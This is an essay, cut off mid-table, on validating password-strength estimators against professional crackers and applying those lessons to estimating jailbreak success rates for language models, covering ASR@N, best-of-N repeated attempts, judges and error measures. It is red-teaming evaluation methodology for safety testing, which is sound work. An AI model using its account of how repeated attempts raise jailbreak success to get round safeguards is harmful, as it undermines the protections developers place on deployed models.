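# Checking Estimates of Jailbreak Success Rates Against Real Attack Campaigns, as Password-Strength Estimators Are Checked

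## Password strength and jailbreak rates as predictions about attackers

A password-strength estimator is a program that predicts how many guesses an attacker would need to find a given password. Websites use estimators to warn people about weak passwords, and researchers use them to compare the rules that organisations set for passwords. The prediction has to be fast, because real cracking can take days. *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation* (David and Wool, 2019) describes an estimator that draws on 905 million leaked passwords and produces an estimate in under a second.

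Safety tests of AI language models produce a similar figure. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. An automated test tries an attack on a set of harmful requests and reports the share for which the attack worked. That share can be read as a forecast of how often attackers will succeed once the model is in public use.

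Password researchers have compared their forecasts with actual cracking, including cracking by hired professionals. It is less clear which outcome should serve as the ground truth for scoring estimates of jailbreak success rates.

Neither a password-strength estimate nor a jailbreak rate describes the target alone. *A Canonical Password Strength Measure* (2015) argues that strength is a property of a hypothetical attack, not of the password. An attacker whose dictionary contains only one long random string would guess that string on the first try. Calling the string strong assumes, reasonably, that no one would attack that way. Every strength figure therefore needs an attacker model, meaning stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, tools, access and budget.

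### Guess numbers

Suppose an attacker has four common passwords and one trick, which is to add a 1 at the end. The attacker tries all the plain passwords before using the trick, so the list of guesses begins:

1. 123456
2. password
3. iloveyou
4. princess
5. 1234561
6. password1

A password's guess number is the number of guesses this particular method takes to reach it. In this list, "princess" has guess number 4 and "password1" has guess number 6. A second attacker uses the same words and the same trick, but tries each word without the 1 and then with it before moving to the next word. For this attacker, "password1" has guess number 4 and "princess" has guess number 7. Which password is stronger therefore depends on the order in which the attacker guesses.

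Two popular cracking programs, John the Ripper and Hashcat, differ in this way, as Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) explain in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*. The password "iceman1232" took John the Ripper 595,300,840 guesses, but it took 61,554,045 for a Markov model, which orders its guesses by how likely each character is to follow the ones before it.

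An estimator can calculate a password's place in the list of guesses without generating the guesses before it. Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues introduced calculators that do this in *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012). Suppose a guessing method tries every string of L characters from an alphabet of N, taking first characters in order of popularity. If the password's first character is the k-th in that order, the method makes (k − 1) × N^(L−1) wrong guesses before it tries any string with the right first character. For a password of eight lowercase letters that begins with the third most popular one, that is 2 × 26^7, or about 16 billion. Repeating the calculation for each later character gives the exact guess number in a few steps.

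Password cracking is not exhaustive, because every campaign, meaning a logged series of attempts by a stated attacker within a stated budget, has a cutoff. Kelley and colleagues stopped one of their calculators at 50 trillion guesses. In the study by Ur and colleagues, professionals attacked three sets of passwords and cracked 44% of one set and 33% of each of the others within 100 trillion guesses. For the remaining passwords, the campaign gives only a lower bound on the number of guesses those professionals would need.

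### Online and offline guessing

How large a guess number needs to be depends on where the attacker guesses. In online guessing, the attacker submits guesses to a live login page, and the server can count failures and lock the account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, tells services to disable a password after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. Without a lockout, an attacker making one guess every ten seconds could make about 50,000 in six days.

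In offline guessing, an attacker works from a stolen password file. A well-run service stores only hashes of passwords, which are scrambled values that are easy to compute from a password and impractical to reverse. The attacker can hash one guess after another and look for a match without interference from a server. Only computing power limits the number of guesses, and that limit is high. With a fast hash function, Ur and colleagues could make a quadrillion guesses in three days on a single graphics card worth roughly $500. Many services use deliberately slow hash functions to reduce that rate.

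A password can withstand 100 online guesses but not 100 trillion offline ones, so any measure that ignores how many attempts the attacker can make will be wrong in some cases.

### Why entropy rules gave way

The older measure, entropy, left it out. Entropy comes from information theory and measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. In 2006 NIST published a rule for estimating the entropy of passwords from their length and the types of character they had to contain. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues described and tested the rule in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010).

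Under the rule, the first character counted for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 each, the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5 each, and any after that for 1 each. A requirement to use capitals and non-letters added 6 bits, and a check against a dictionary added up to 6 more. An attacker's chance of success was supposed to be the number of guesses divided by 2^H, where H is the total number of bits.

A seven-character minimum scores 4 + (6 × 2) = 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, so an attacker with 64 guesses should succeed about 0.1% of the time. Weir and colleagues tested this prediction on passwords from RockYou, a maker of social network applications from which a hacker had stolen more than 32 million passwords. They built a list of guesses from one part of the leak and used it to attack another part. With 64 guesses they cracked 3.21% of the passwords of seven or more characters, about 33 times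 the predicted share. An error like this is unsafe because it makes a target look harder to break than it is.

The rule also failed in the opposite direction. It predicts that 50,000 guesses will crack about 76% of those passwords, but they cracked only a little over 25%. Many people choose the same few passwords, which are guessed almost at once, while a long tail of unusual ones takes far more guesses. The formula gives a straight line instead, and changing the number of bits per character changes only its slope, which can't make it fit the data.

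There is a weakness in this test. RockYou had not imposed a seven-character rule, so Weir and colleagues had to sort existing passwords by length after the fact, and people who choose a longer password voluntarily may be more careful in other ways too. Kelley and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting online participants to create 12,000 passwords under seven different policies. (They also found that passwords which merely happen to satisfy a policy do not resist guessing in the same way as passwords created under it.)

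NIST's rule gave two of the policies the same score, 30 bits. One required only sixteen characters. The other required eight, with capital and lowercase letters, a digit and a symbol, and no dictionary word. After one billion guesses, a simulated attack with unusually good training data had cracked 9.5% of the sixteen-character passwords and only 1.4% of the others. By the end of the attack, it had cracked 14.6% of the sixteen-character passwords and 26.4% of the others. No single score could have ranked these policies correctly, because the ranking depends on how many guesses the attacker makes.

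Character-type rules help less than hoped because people follow them in predictable ways. In an example from NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, someone who would have picked "password" picks "Password1" when the site requires a capital and a number, and "Password1!" when it also requires a symbol. Researchers responded by switching to guess numbers. In 2016, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu's *A Survey on Security Metrics* described password measures as one of the few better understood kinds of security metric, but warned against relying on a single cracking method.

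NIST's current guidance forbids rules about character types and relies on a blocklist of common passwords and a minimum length, which is fifteen characters for a password used without a second factor. It does not ask services to compute guess numbers. David and Wool noted in 2019 that strength estimates based on counting character types were still in use elsewhere, although they were widely known to be inaccurate.

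### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

"Jailbreak" is an older word for getting round the restrictions on a private system, according to *RICoTA* (2025), a study of attempts to break a chatbot. In language-model testing, a jailbreak attempt has three parts, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the model responds, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) scores the response 1 if the attempt worked and 0 if it did not.

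The attack success rate, or ASR, summarises these scores. Some authors report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. The two can differ greatly when an attacker can try again. ASR@N removes the ambiguity because it is defined as the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

If an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 harmful requests at the first attempt, ASR@1 is 5%. If it has succeeded on 40 of them by the hundredth attempt at each, ASR@100 is 40%. Both figures describe the same model under the same attack, and a developer could truthfully publish either.

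The 40% also implies that the requests differ widely, with a few that break often and many that hardly ever do. If every request had the same 5% chance of breaking at each independent attempt, the chance of surviving 100 attempts would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and nearly all the requests would have broken, but sixty survived. The same kind of bunching made the entropy formula fail. Predicting ASR@1000 requires estimating this spread as well as the average.

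The ranking of jailbreak attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack with the lower success rate after one attempt (ASR@1) had the higher success rate by the fifteenth.

Still, ASR@N differs from a guess number in two ways. A fixed cracking method reaches a given password after the same number of guesses every time, but language models usually generate responses partly at random, so a harmful request has some probability of succeeding at each attempt. Success is also harder to recognise for jailbreaks. A guessed password either matches the hash or does not, whereas a judge must decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes how much the criterion varies between studies.

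### What validation can ask

Testers can validate an estimate in at least three senses, and success in one does not carry over to the others.

The narrowest check is whether a shortcut gives the same result as a longer run of the same attack. A guess-number calculator passes if it gives the number of guesses the cracking program would have needed. The jailbreak equivalent is to test the forecast by Feng and colleagues, which uses 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with the attack, model and judge held fixed. This check is the easiest to run because the tester controls everything in it. But a calculator can pass even if no competent criminal would use the cracking method it models.

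Automated attacks may not reproduce what skilled attackers achieve, because skilled people change their approach based on what has worked so far, which a program running through a fixed list cannot do. Password researchers had assumed for years that their automated methods were a fair stand-in for skilled attackers, and Ur and colleagues were the first to test that assumption against professionals. The corresponding check for language models would compare automated attacks with attacks by human experts, on the same model and with the same requests.

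Even a perfect imitation of an expert attacker could be tested on the wrong targets, so either result may differ from what happens to real ones. The participants recruited by Kelley and colleagues needed their passwords a few days later to collect a small bonus, which gave them some incentive to behave normally, but the passwords didn't protect anything as valuable as their savings. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) studied the single-sign-on passwords that people at a university actually used. Similarly, a benchmark of harmful requests is a substitute for the requests that attackers make to a deployed chatbot, with whatever filters and account bans its operator has added, and it may or may not be a good one.

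Three searches in 2026, two of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, found no published work that proposes applying the whole password method to jailbreaks, though three searches are too few to show that none exists. For now, conclusions about how well the method would transfer are inferences from the separate literatures on passwords and jailbreaks.

Some related work does focus on the attacker's effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues object that ASR under a fixed number of queries ignores how much computation each attack needs, which can differ by orders of magnitude. They propose measuring effort in arithmetic operations instead. Password researchers face the same issue when one cracking method needs fewer guesses but takes much longer to produce each one.

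MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. Reducing the attack's error rate to ε takes at least log(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the information each response leaks about what the attacker is after. A real attacker may need many more. The bound resembles a guess number, but a guess number is tied to a particular attack method and would include the extra queries that method needs.

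## Experiments that checked password estimates against professional crackers

Before 2015, most password researchers measured strength with a single cracking method, and many used its default settings. To compare such methods with professionals, Ur and colleagues hired KoreLogic, a security firm that recovers passwords for large companies, and ran four automated methods against the same passwords.

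### The passwords and the attackers

The passwords came from earlier studies in which people recruited online created them under different rules. The character types in the table are lowercase letters, capitals, digits and symbols.

| Set | Rule | Passwords | Share KoreLogic cracked within 10^14 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 or more characters | 3,062 | no attempt |
| Complex | 8 or more characters, all four types, no dictionary word | 3,000 | 44% |
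| LongBasic | 16 or more characters | 2,054 | 33% |
| LongComplex | 12 or more characters, at least three types | 990 | 33% |

A separate pilot set held another 4,239 passwords of the Complex kind.

No major leak contained passwords created under strict rules, and professional crackers would already have studied any large leak. Stolen passwords were therefore less suitable, though they would have been easier to get. The researchers did not give KoreLogic the Basic set because ordinary software could crack most of it.

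All four automated methods started from the same 19.4 million entries, which combined dictionaries with passwords leaked from MySpace, RockYou and Yahoo. John the Ripper and Hashcat take a list of words and apply mangling rules, which are scripted edits such as capitalising the first letter or adding a digit. The other two methods, a Markov model and a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), came from academic research. The PCFG learns templates from its training data, such as six letters followed by two digits for "monkey99", and builds guesses by filling common templates with common pieces.

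KoreLogic's analysts also used John the Ripper and Hashcat, but with private wordlists and rules that they had refined over ten years of auditing passwords. An analyst wrote new rules for each set before the attack began, and wrote more after 10 trillion (10^13) guesses, based on the passwords cracked by then. Companies rarely require very long passwords, so the analysts had little experience with them. To make up for this, the researchers randomly split the LongBasic and LongComplex sets in half, gave KoreLogic one half of each in plain text to study, and used the other half as the test.

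The campaigns stopped after very different numbers of guesses. KoreLogic made more than 10^14 guesses against each set. Against the Complex set, the PCFG made 10^12 and the Markov model only about 50 million, because extending its list of guesses came to require too much computation.

### Where the professionals gained their advantage

KoreLogic finished ahead of every individual automated method, but it was behind for much of the campaign. On the LongBasic passwords, all the automated methods did better for the first million guesses. On the LongComplex passwords, automated guessing stayed ahead until past 10^13 guesses, and by that point KoreLogic had cracked very few. After its analyst rewrote the rules, KoreLogic cracked about a third of the set between 10^13 and 10^14 guesses.

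Ten times as many guesses will crack more passwords whatever the rules, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the new rules caused the jump. Hashcat provides a rough comparison because it was the only automated method to pass 10^13 guesses on all the sets. It kept finding passwords beyond that point, but with no comparable jump.

The pilot gives better evidence, because the researchers limited what KoreLogic could use in four trials:

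- The researchers' wordlist, with KoreLogic's own rules.
- KoreLogic's own wordlist, with a public set of rules from a 2010 cracking contest.
- KoreLogic's own wordlist and rules.
- KoreLogic's own wordlist and rules, plus permission to change both during the attack.

The private rules mattered far more than the private wordlist. Changing the attack while it was running also had a large effect as soon as the analysts did it, which in the pilot was after 10^14 guesses. An automated test that copied only an expert's starting materials would therefore miss part of the threat an expert poses.

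### Default settings and the 2% result

Hashcat has no official default rules, but people commonly use Best64, a set that comes with it. Hashcat cracked about 2% of the Complex passwords with Best64 and 30% with the same wordlist and a much larger set of rules. John the Ripper cracked under 3% with its stock rules and 29% with an expanded set.

The low figures are misleading because they reflect how few guesses the tools made. Of the four Hashcat rule sets that Ur and colleagues tried, Best64 was the most efficient per guess, but it ran out of guesses. John the Ripper's stock rules produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that satisfied the Complex policy. Treating the 2% as a measure of password strength is an unsafe error, since it makes the other 98% look as if they had withstood an attack that had barely started. The effect was milder for the Basic and LongBasic sets. Ur and colleagues cited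 eight earlier studies that relied on unoptimised settings.

Academic methods were sensitive to their set-up too. The researchers compared their PCFG with an approximation of the version Weir and co-authors published in 2009. On 350 all-digit passwords, the older version cracked about half within 10 million guesses. It then cracked no more of them in 10^14 guesses because of the way it assigned probabilities. Adding passwords created under the targets' policy to the training data also improved the PCFG on three of the four sets. Naming an estimator only as "PCFG" or "Hashcat" therefore does not fully describe it.

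The same mistake is possible with jailbreaks. If a tester runs one published attack without modifying it, and the attack soon runs out of variations, the success rate will be low however weak the model's safeguards are.

### Min_auto, the lowest guess number

Each automated method missed some passwords that another found. Ur and colleagues therefore gave each password the lowest guess number from any of the four methods and called it Min_auto. For example, the Min_auto of "iceman1232" is at most about 62 million, the Markov model's guess number for that password.

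Taking the minimum helps most when the methods crack different passwords. On the Basic set, leaving out the Markov model because of its early cutoffs, three quarters of the passwords cracked by any of the other three methods were cracked by all three. On the LongBasic set, that share was only 6%. On each of the three harder sets, 28% of the cracked passwords were cracked by only one method.

On the Complex set, John the Ripper needed almost 10^12 guesses to crack 30% of the passwords and Hashcat needed more than 10^13, while Min_auto needed just under 10^11.

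Up to about 10^13 guesses, where the automated runs were ending, KoreLogic never did substantially better than Min_auto and often did worse. Min_auto is therefore a conservative stand-in for the professionals, since its errors usually make passwords look weaker than KoreLogic found them. No single automated method worked as a stand-in. On the LongBasic set, for example, Hashcat finished with just over 20% of passwords cracked, the PCFG with 16% and John the Ripper with 10%, compared with 33% for KoreLogic.

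Min_auto slightly overstates how well automated cracking performs because it picks the best method for each password after the fact, while a real attacker doesn't know which method will guess it first. An attacker who rotated among all four methods could need up to four times as many guesses to reach a given password as Min_auto indicates. That correction is small compared with the differences between methods, which are often a factor of ten or more.

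The comparison measures the share of passwords cracked, so it doesn't show that KoreLogic and the software cracked the same ones. KoreLogic's late jump also came at roughly the point where the automated runs stopped, so the study doesn't show whether the professionals would have clearly outperformed Min_auto at 10^15 or 10^16 guesses.

Nearly 70% of the LongComplex passwords withstood every method, even after trillions of guesses. For those passwords, the experiment can only rule out estimates that the failed attacks would have cracked them easily.

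### Whole sets and single passwords

Ur and colleagues found that an organisation choosing between password rules would reach similar conclusions with any of the four methods, provided it had configured the method well. With all four, the Basic passwords were easy to crack and the LongBasic ones were relatively vulnerable early on. After trillions of guesses, every method that got that far rated LongComplex passwords as stronger than Complex ones. Min_auto's results for the password sets also mostly matched KoreLogic's, although Min_auto made LongComplex passwords look more vulnerable over the first 10^12 guesses.

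Estimates for single passwords were much less reliable. Among passwords that John the Ripper or the PCFG had cracked, the two methods' guess numbers differed by more than a factor of ten for 51%. The share was 41% for the Markov model and the PCFG, and 37% for John the Ripper and the Markov model. These figures may understate the disagreement, because when only one method had cracked a password, the researchers gave the other method a guess number just past its cutoff, and the true number could be far higher.

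John the Ripper, for example, guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try. The PCFG never guessed it in 10^12 tries against the Complex set, so the two methods differ by a factor of more than a billion. The PCFG missed it because it splits a password wherever the type of character changes, which turns "P@ssw0rd" into "P", "@", "ssw", "0" and "rd", and it keeps no record that those pieces belong together. A website that relied on the PCFG alone could therefore tell a customer that "P@ssw0rd!" was a strong password.

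The errors went in both directions. The PCFG guessed "12345678password" after 130,555 attempts, and John the Ripper never guessed it.

The results for whole sets were probably steadier because, when a method overrates some passwords and underrates others, the errors partly cancel out in a total. They don't cancel when a study concentrates on one feature that a method handles badly, so researchers using different tools could disagree about whether adding a digit helps. For Basic passwords, going from one character type to two reduced the Markov model's success from 63% to 52%, while John the Ripper's barely moved, from 72% to 70%, and the PCFG's rose from 78% to 86%.

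In a jailbreak test, a single harmful request is the equivalent of a single password. An automated attack might give a developer a reasonable estimate of the overall success rate but a poor idea of which requests are most at risk. Password data can't show whether this happens in practice.

### Weaknesses in the design

This experiment used one firm's performance as its ground truth. Ur and colleagues argued that the firm, KoreLogic, was representative of expert crackers, noting that it had run a well-known cracking contest since 2010. Running the contest is evidence of skill, but it reveals little about how much experts vary. With only one firm, the study cannot separate what professionals in general can do from what these analysts did that month.

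The two sides of the comparison were not fully independent either. The 5,146 rules the researchers added to John the Ripper came from KoreLogic, which had released them for its 2010 contest. Most of the Hashcat rules came from Matt Marx of the security company MWR InfoSecurity, who used them in his own password audits. The automated methods therefore contained a good deal of professional knowledge. The result supports the claim that software supplied with experts' rules can come close to matching an expert, but it is much weaker evidence about software without them.

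A minor possible conflict of interest is that Sean Segreti, a co-author of the study, had joined KoreLogic by the time Melicher, Ur and colleagues published *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* in 2017.

The passwords also protected nothing of value. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the automated attacks on 15,000 passwords from the RockYou leak and 15,000 from a Yahoo leak, all with at least eight characters. The results were close to those for the Basic set. This is reassuring about Basic passwords, but KoreLogic attacked three other sets, and no leak had suitable password rules for checking those.

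The researchers compared methods only at equal numbers of guesses, which limits the effect of the unequal cutoffs. The cutoffs still change what Min_auto means, because on the Complex set the Markov model could contribute nothing new after about 50 million guesses. From then on, Min_auto was the best of three methods. Running the Markov model for longer could only have lowered Min_auto or left it unchanged, so the finding that Min_auto was conservative would still hold.

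A more serious problem is that guess numbers don't measure the time and hardware each guess takes. In three days on a $10,000 server, the Markov model generated 10^10 guesses and the PCFG simulated 10^13. Hashcat made 10^15 in the same time on much cheaper hardware. If the Markov model reached a password at guess 10^10 and Hashcat reached it at guess 10^14, the password would seem 10,000 times harder for Hashcat, even though Hashcat would reach it in about seven hours and the Markov model would take three days.

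The right measure depends on how the website stored its passwords. If it used a slow hash function, checking each guess takes so long that the time spent generating it hardly matters, and an attacker does best with a method that needs few guesses. With a fast hash function, Hashcat's speed gives it the advantage. Liu describes the same trade-off in *Reasoning Analytically About Password Cracking Software*, between probabilistic models, which are efficient per guess but slow in real time, and tools such as Hashcat, which are fast but less efficient per guess. Ur and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of guess numbers, but their main comparison still counts every guess as equal.

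### Neural networks and combined guessers

The first major challenge to the 2015 ranking of methods came from the same research group. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) proposed guessing passwords with a neural network that predicts one character at a time. The network was more accurate than any other single method they tested. But Melicher and colleagues reported in 2017 that taking the lowest guess number across all the methods, including the network, still did better, so the network reduced the need for Min_auto but did not remove it.

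Part of the network's lead in later comparisons may come from its training data. Ur and colleagues had set up an online service that runs all their methods for other researchers, and by 2017 more than 30 universities were using it. According to David and Wool, the service trained its neural network on 105 million passwords and its other methods on 33 million. To keep the comparison fair, they trained their own estimator twice, on collections close to those two sizes. Researchers who rely only on the service's results can't tell how much of the network's lead is due to its method.

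Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, looked more closely at why combinations work. They trained six guessers on the same leaked passwords and measured how far their lists of guesses overlapped. The guessers often produced quite different passwords. Combinations of guessers that need little computation cracked about as many passwords as computationally intensive ones did, and ran faster. These results support the reasoning behind Min_auto and partly answer the objection about the resources required, since a tester may not need the most computationally intensive method.

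The best method also depends on how many guesses the attack makes. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) draws on Liu and co-authors' comparison of ten cracking models on six password leaks. No single model was enough for the whole range of guess counts, so the paper uses five in its own analysis. At any given number of guesses, at least one of the five beats each model it left out.

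### Automating what the experts did

KoreLogic's success depended on well-matched rules and on learning during the attack. Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues tried to automate both in *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning* (2020).

To imitate the experts' choice of rules, the researchers trained a neural network to predict which rules suit which words. People often add digits to a name, for example, but less often to a string of digits. The program then skips the unpromising combinations. In their tests it typically applied only 10% to 15% of the rules to each word and still cracked nearly as many passwords, so about 90% of the guesses in an ordinary attack were wasted.

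To imitate learning, they added each cracked password to the wordlist so that the program could build new guesses from it. In an attack on passwords from phpBB, a software site, the program happened to turn "steph" into "phpphp", which was a real password. Many users had put the site's name into their passwords, so "phpphp" led to many related passwords.

The learning step made the choice of starting wordlist much less important. Against passwords from Animoto, a video service, an ordinary attack cracked 15% when it started from the small phpBB list and more than 80% when it started from a list of 36 million passwords. With learning, the attack cracked about 80% from either list. The gap without learning confirms the 2015 warning about configuration, and learning offers a partial remedy.

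Pasquini and colleagues describe their method as a closer model of real attackers, which is plausible. They tested it against other software, including the 2016 neural network, which it beat on two of three leaks, but not against professionals. An automated attack can copy two things that experts do and still perform worse than they do for other reasons, so the claim needs the kind of test that Ur and colleagues ran.

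A similar remedy helps administrators who want to test a site's passwords but can't easily tell which leaked passwords are similar enough to train on, because they normally can't read the site's own. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023) presents a model that adjusts itself to a site by using its users' email addresses. The paper compares this model on 100 leaks with six other models and with the min-auto of those six, a measure that had been used as a stand-in for professionals eight years earlier.

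### Guessing models of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt six neural guessers and trained and tested them under the same conditions on eight sets of leaked passwords, using more than 15,000 hours of computing time. Each guesser had up to 500 million guesses at passwords of at most twelve characters.

The neural network from 2016 outperformed the newer ones, cracking 49% of the test passwords on average. PassGPT, a guesser based on the language model GPT-2, cracked 37%, and the other four cracked between 9% and 15%. Older tools were competitive on some leaks. Hashcat beat every neural guesser except the 2016 network on two small leaks, and the PCFG came within a few percentage points of that network on the two hardest leaks.

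Corrias and colleagues also confirmed that different models guess different passwords and that combining them guesses more than the best single model, though the benefit varied a lot. Adding PassGPT to the 2016 network helped noticeably on some leaks, but on two others, combining all six models gained only about one percentage point. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of combining, since six models with 500 million guesses each make up to six times as many guesses as one.

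Mismatched training data hurt performance more than the choice between the 2016 network and PassGPT did. After training on RockYou passwords, the 2016 network cracked 60% of a held-out RockYou sample but only 19% of passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Testing a guesser on passwords from the same source as its training data can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do on passwords from other sources.

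The 2025 ranking is based on five hundred million guesses, a tiny fraction of the 10^13 that KoreLogic had made in the 2015 experiment before its analyst rewrote the rules. That is also too few to judge Hashcat fairly, because Hashcat tries every rule on one word before moving to the next. With a long wordlist, it will have covered only a small part of the list by then, and in 2015 it performed poorly until it had made trillions of guesses. The 2025 ranking is informative about attacks on slow hashes, where an attacker can't make many guesses, but much less so about attacks on fast ones.

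Researchers have continued to propose new password guessers, including an adaptive one in *KAPG* (2025) and one in *PassGPT+* (2026) that draws on prior knowledge of language. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) examines empirically why large language models struggle with password cracking. Models have improved quickly since then, so that weakness may not last.

Corrias and colleagues scored their guessers on how many leaked passwords they matched and didn't compare them with a human attacker. That is a sound way to decide which program guesses best, but it doesn't test whether the best program or combination still keeps up with a professional who has ten more years of rules and their own neural network.

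## Error measures for password meters, and what they would show about jailbreak estimates

Most comparisons of guessing programs count how many passwords each one cracks. A password meter, which rates a password while someone is choosing it, needs a different test because it makes a separate prediction about every password. A meter might correctly predict that an attack will crack 40% of a set and still be wrong about which passwords make up the 40%. *Comparing Password Ranking Algorithms on Real-World Password Datasets* makes a related criticism of the usual graph of guesses against share cracked, which captures only the total density of the uncracked passwords, and the same criticism applies to a graph of ASR@N.

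Researchers have measured the error of password meters in several ways, and which meter is best can depend on the measure used. The same could happen with estimators of jailbreak success. Suppose a developer has five deployments of a language model, and two estimators predict what fraction of attack attempts on each deployment will succeed.

| Deployment | True success rate | Estimator A | Estimator B |
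|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Estimator A reports every rate 100 times too low. If the developer releases only deployments with a rate below 1 in 2,000, A would wrongly pass deployments 2 and 3. If each deployment then faced a million attempts, A would forecast about 1,100 successful jailbreaks in total, but about 111,000 would occur. A still puts the deployments in the right order, so a developer who only wanted to know which was safest would get the right answer.

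Estimator B is exact except that it swaps its estimates for deployments 4 and 5. It makes no mistakes at the 1-in-2,000 threshold, and its forecast of the total is right because the two errors cancel. But a developer who used it to choose the safest deployment would pick number 4 and get ten times as many successful jailbreaks as with number 5.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures only whether an estimator puts targets in the right order. It replaces each value with its rank and, if there are no ties, equals

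1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of targets and d is the difference between a target's true and estimated ranks. A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed one scores −1. Estimator A scores 1. Estimator B has two ranks that are each off by one, so it scores 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. By this measure, the estimator that is wrong by a factor of 100 everywhere is the better one.

Comparing ranks suits password meters because many of them give a score or a probability instead of a guess number. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *No Single Silver Bullet*, credit a 2012 paper with first using Spearman's rank correlation to measure a meter's accuracy. The true order of popular passwords is easy to find by counting how often each appears in a leak, because an attacker limited to a few online guesses does best to try the most common passwords first.

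Plain Spearman correlation weights every password equally, although a mistake about "123456" affects far more accounts than a mistake about a password that twenty people use. To find a better measure, Golla and Dürmuth (2018), in *On the Accuracy of Password Strength Meters*, set out the properties an accurate meter should have and used them to choose among candidate measures. According to Wang and colleagues, Golla and Dürmuth compared 19 weighted measures and chose a weighted form of Spearman's correlation. Golla and Dürmuth then applied it to 45 meters, in 81 variants, from academic papers, password managers, operating systems and websites. All three of their password datasets were English.

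The weighted version is

Σw(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σw(x − x̄)² × Σw(y − ȳ)²)

where x is a password's true rank, y is its estimated rank, w is the number of accounts that use it, and x̄ and ȳ are weighted averages of the ranks. Mistakes about common passwords cost the most.

For jailbreaks, a developer could use the true success rate as the weight. Estimator B would then score 0.996, because it confuses only the two deployments that hardly ever break. Now suppose an estimator C is exact except that it swaps deployments 1 and 2. Its plain Spearman score is also 0.9, but its weighted score is −0.52. (Wang and colleagues give the range of the weighted measure as 0 to 1, but the formula allows negative values.)

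Choosing the weights is harder for jailbreaks than for passwords. A password's popularity determines both how soon a sensible attacker tries it and how many accounts it opens. A deployment's success rate is independent of how many people attack it, and neither figure reflects how much damage a successful attack does. Weighting by traffic could favor a different estimator than weighting by success rate, so a tester should choose the weights before seeing the results.

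Wang and colleagues also checked whether the weighted measure scores crude meters too high, since a meter with only three ratings has fewer chances to get an order wrong. They built a dummy meter that gave every password the same rating, and it scored almost 0, as it should. Anyone proposing an error measure for jailbreak estimates could easily run the same check with a dummy estimator that reports one rate for everything.

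### Absolute error in powers of ten

An absolute log error measures how far an estimate is from the truth:

|log10(estimate) − log10(truth)|

An error of 1 means the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction. We use logarithms because guess numbers run from 1 to beyond 10^14, and an ordinary average of the errors would depend almost entirely on the few largest. Estimator A is off by 2 on every deployment, so its mean error is 2. Estimator B is off by 1 on two of the five, so its mean error is 0.4. B is clearly better on this measure, whereas A was better on Spearman correlation.

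The password "woaini1314", from a Chinese phrase meaning "I love you forever", shows how large these errors can be. It is the 18th most common password in a leak from Dodonew, a Chinese e-commerce site, so an attacker guessing the site's passwords in order of popularity would reach it on guess 18. The meter zxcvbn, built mainly for English speakers, estimated 85,143,792 guesses, an error of 6.7 orders of magnitude. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of its dictionaries with Chinese ones, the estimate fell to 63, an error of 0.5.

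Zxcvbn breaks a password into familiar patterns, such as common words, dates and runs of neighbouring keys, and estimates a guess number from them. Wheeler (2016), in *zxcvbn*, compared its estimates for leaked passwords with the best of four guessing attacks, much as Min_auto takes the lowest guess number from several methods. The estimates were accurate up to about 10^5 guesses with 1.5 megabytes of compressed data, but only up to about 10^3 with 29 kilobytes. That range covers the online attacks Wheeler had in mind but is far below the number of guesses possible in an offline attack.

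Jailbreak testers could follow Wheeler and report the number of attempts up to which their estimates remain accurate. A single average error over all targets can hide that an estimator works well for attackers who make a hundred attempts but badly for those who make a million.

### Counting unsafe errors

Log error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although they have different consequences. If a meter underrates a strong password, the user wastes time thinking of another, but if it overrates a weak one, the user keeps a password that an attacker can guess. An error is unsafe if the estimated guess number is too high or the estimated jailbreak rate is too low. Estimator A makes five unsafe errors. Estimator B makes one, on deployment 4, and its error on deployment 5 is safe.

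Melicher and colleagues counted unsafe errors when they turned their neural network into a meter small enough to run in a web browser. As ground truth, they used the lowest guess number from five methods, including a larger version of the network. They sorted guess numbers into bins, each covering four powers of ten, and counted an error whenever a meter placed a password in the wrong bin. The Basic and Complex sets below are those from the KoreLogic study, except that the Complex set has three fewer passwords.

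| Password set | Meter | All errors | Unsafe errors |
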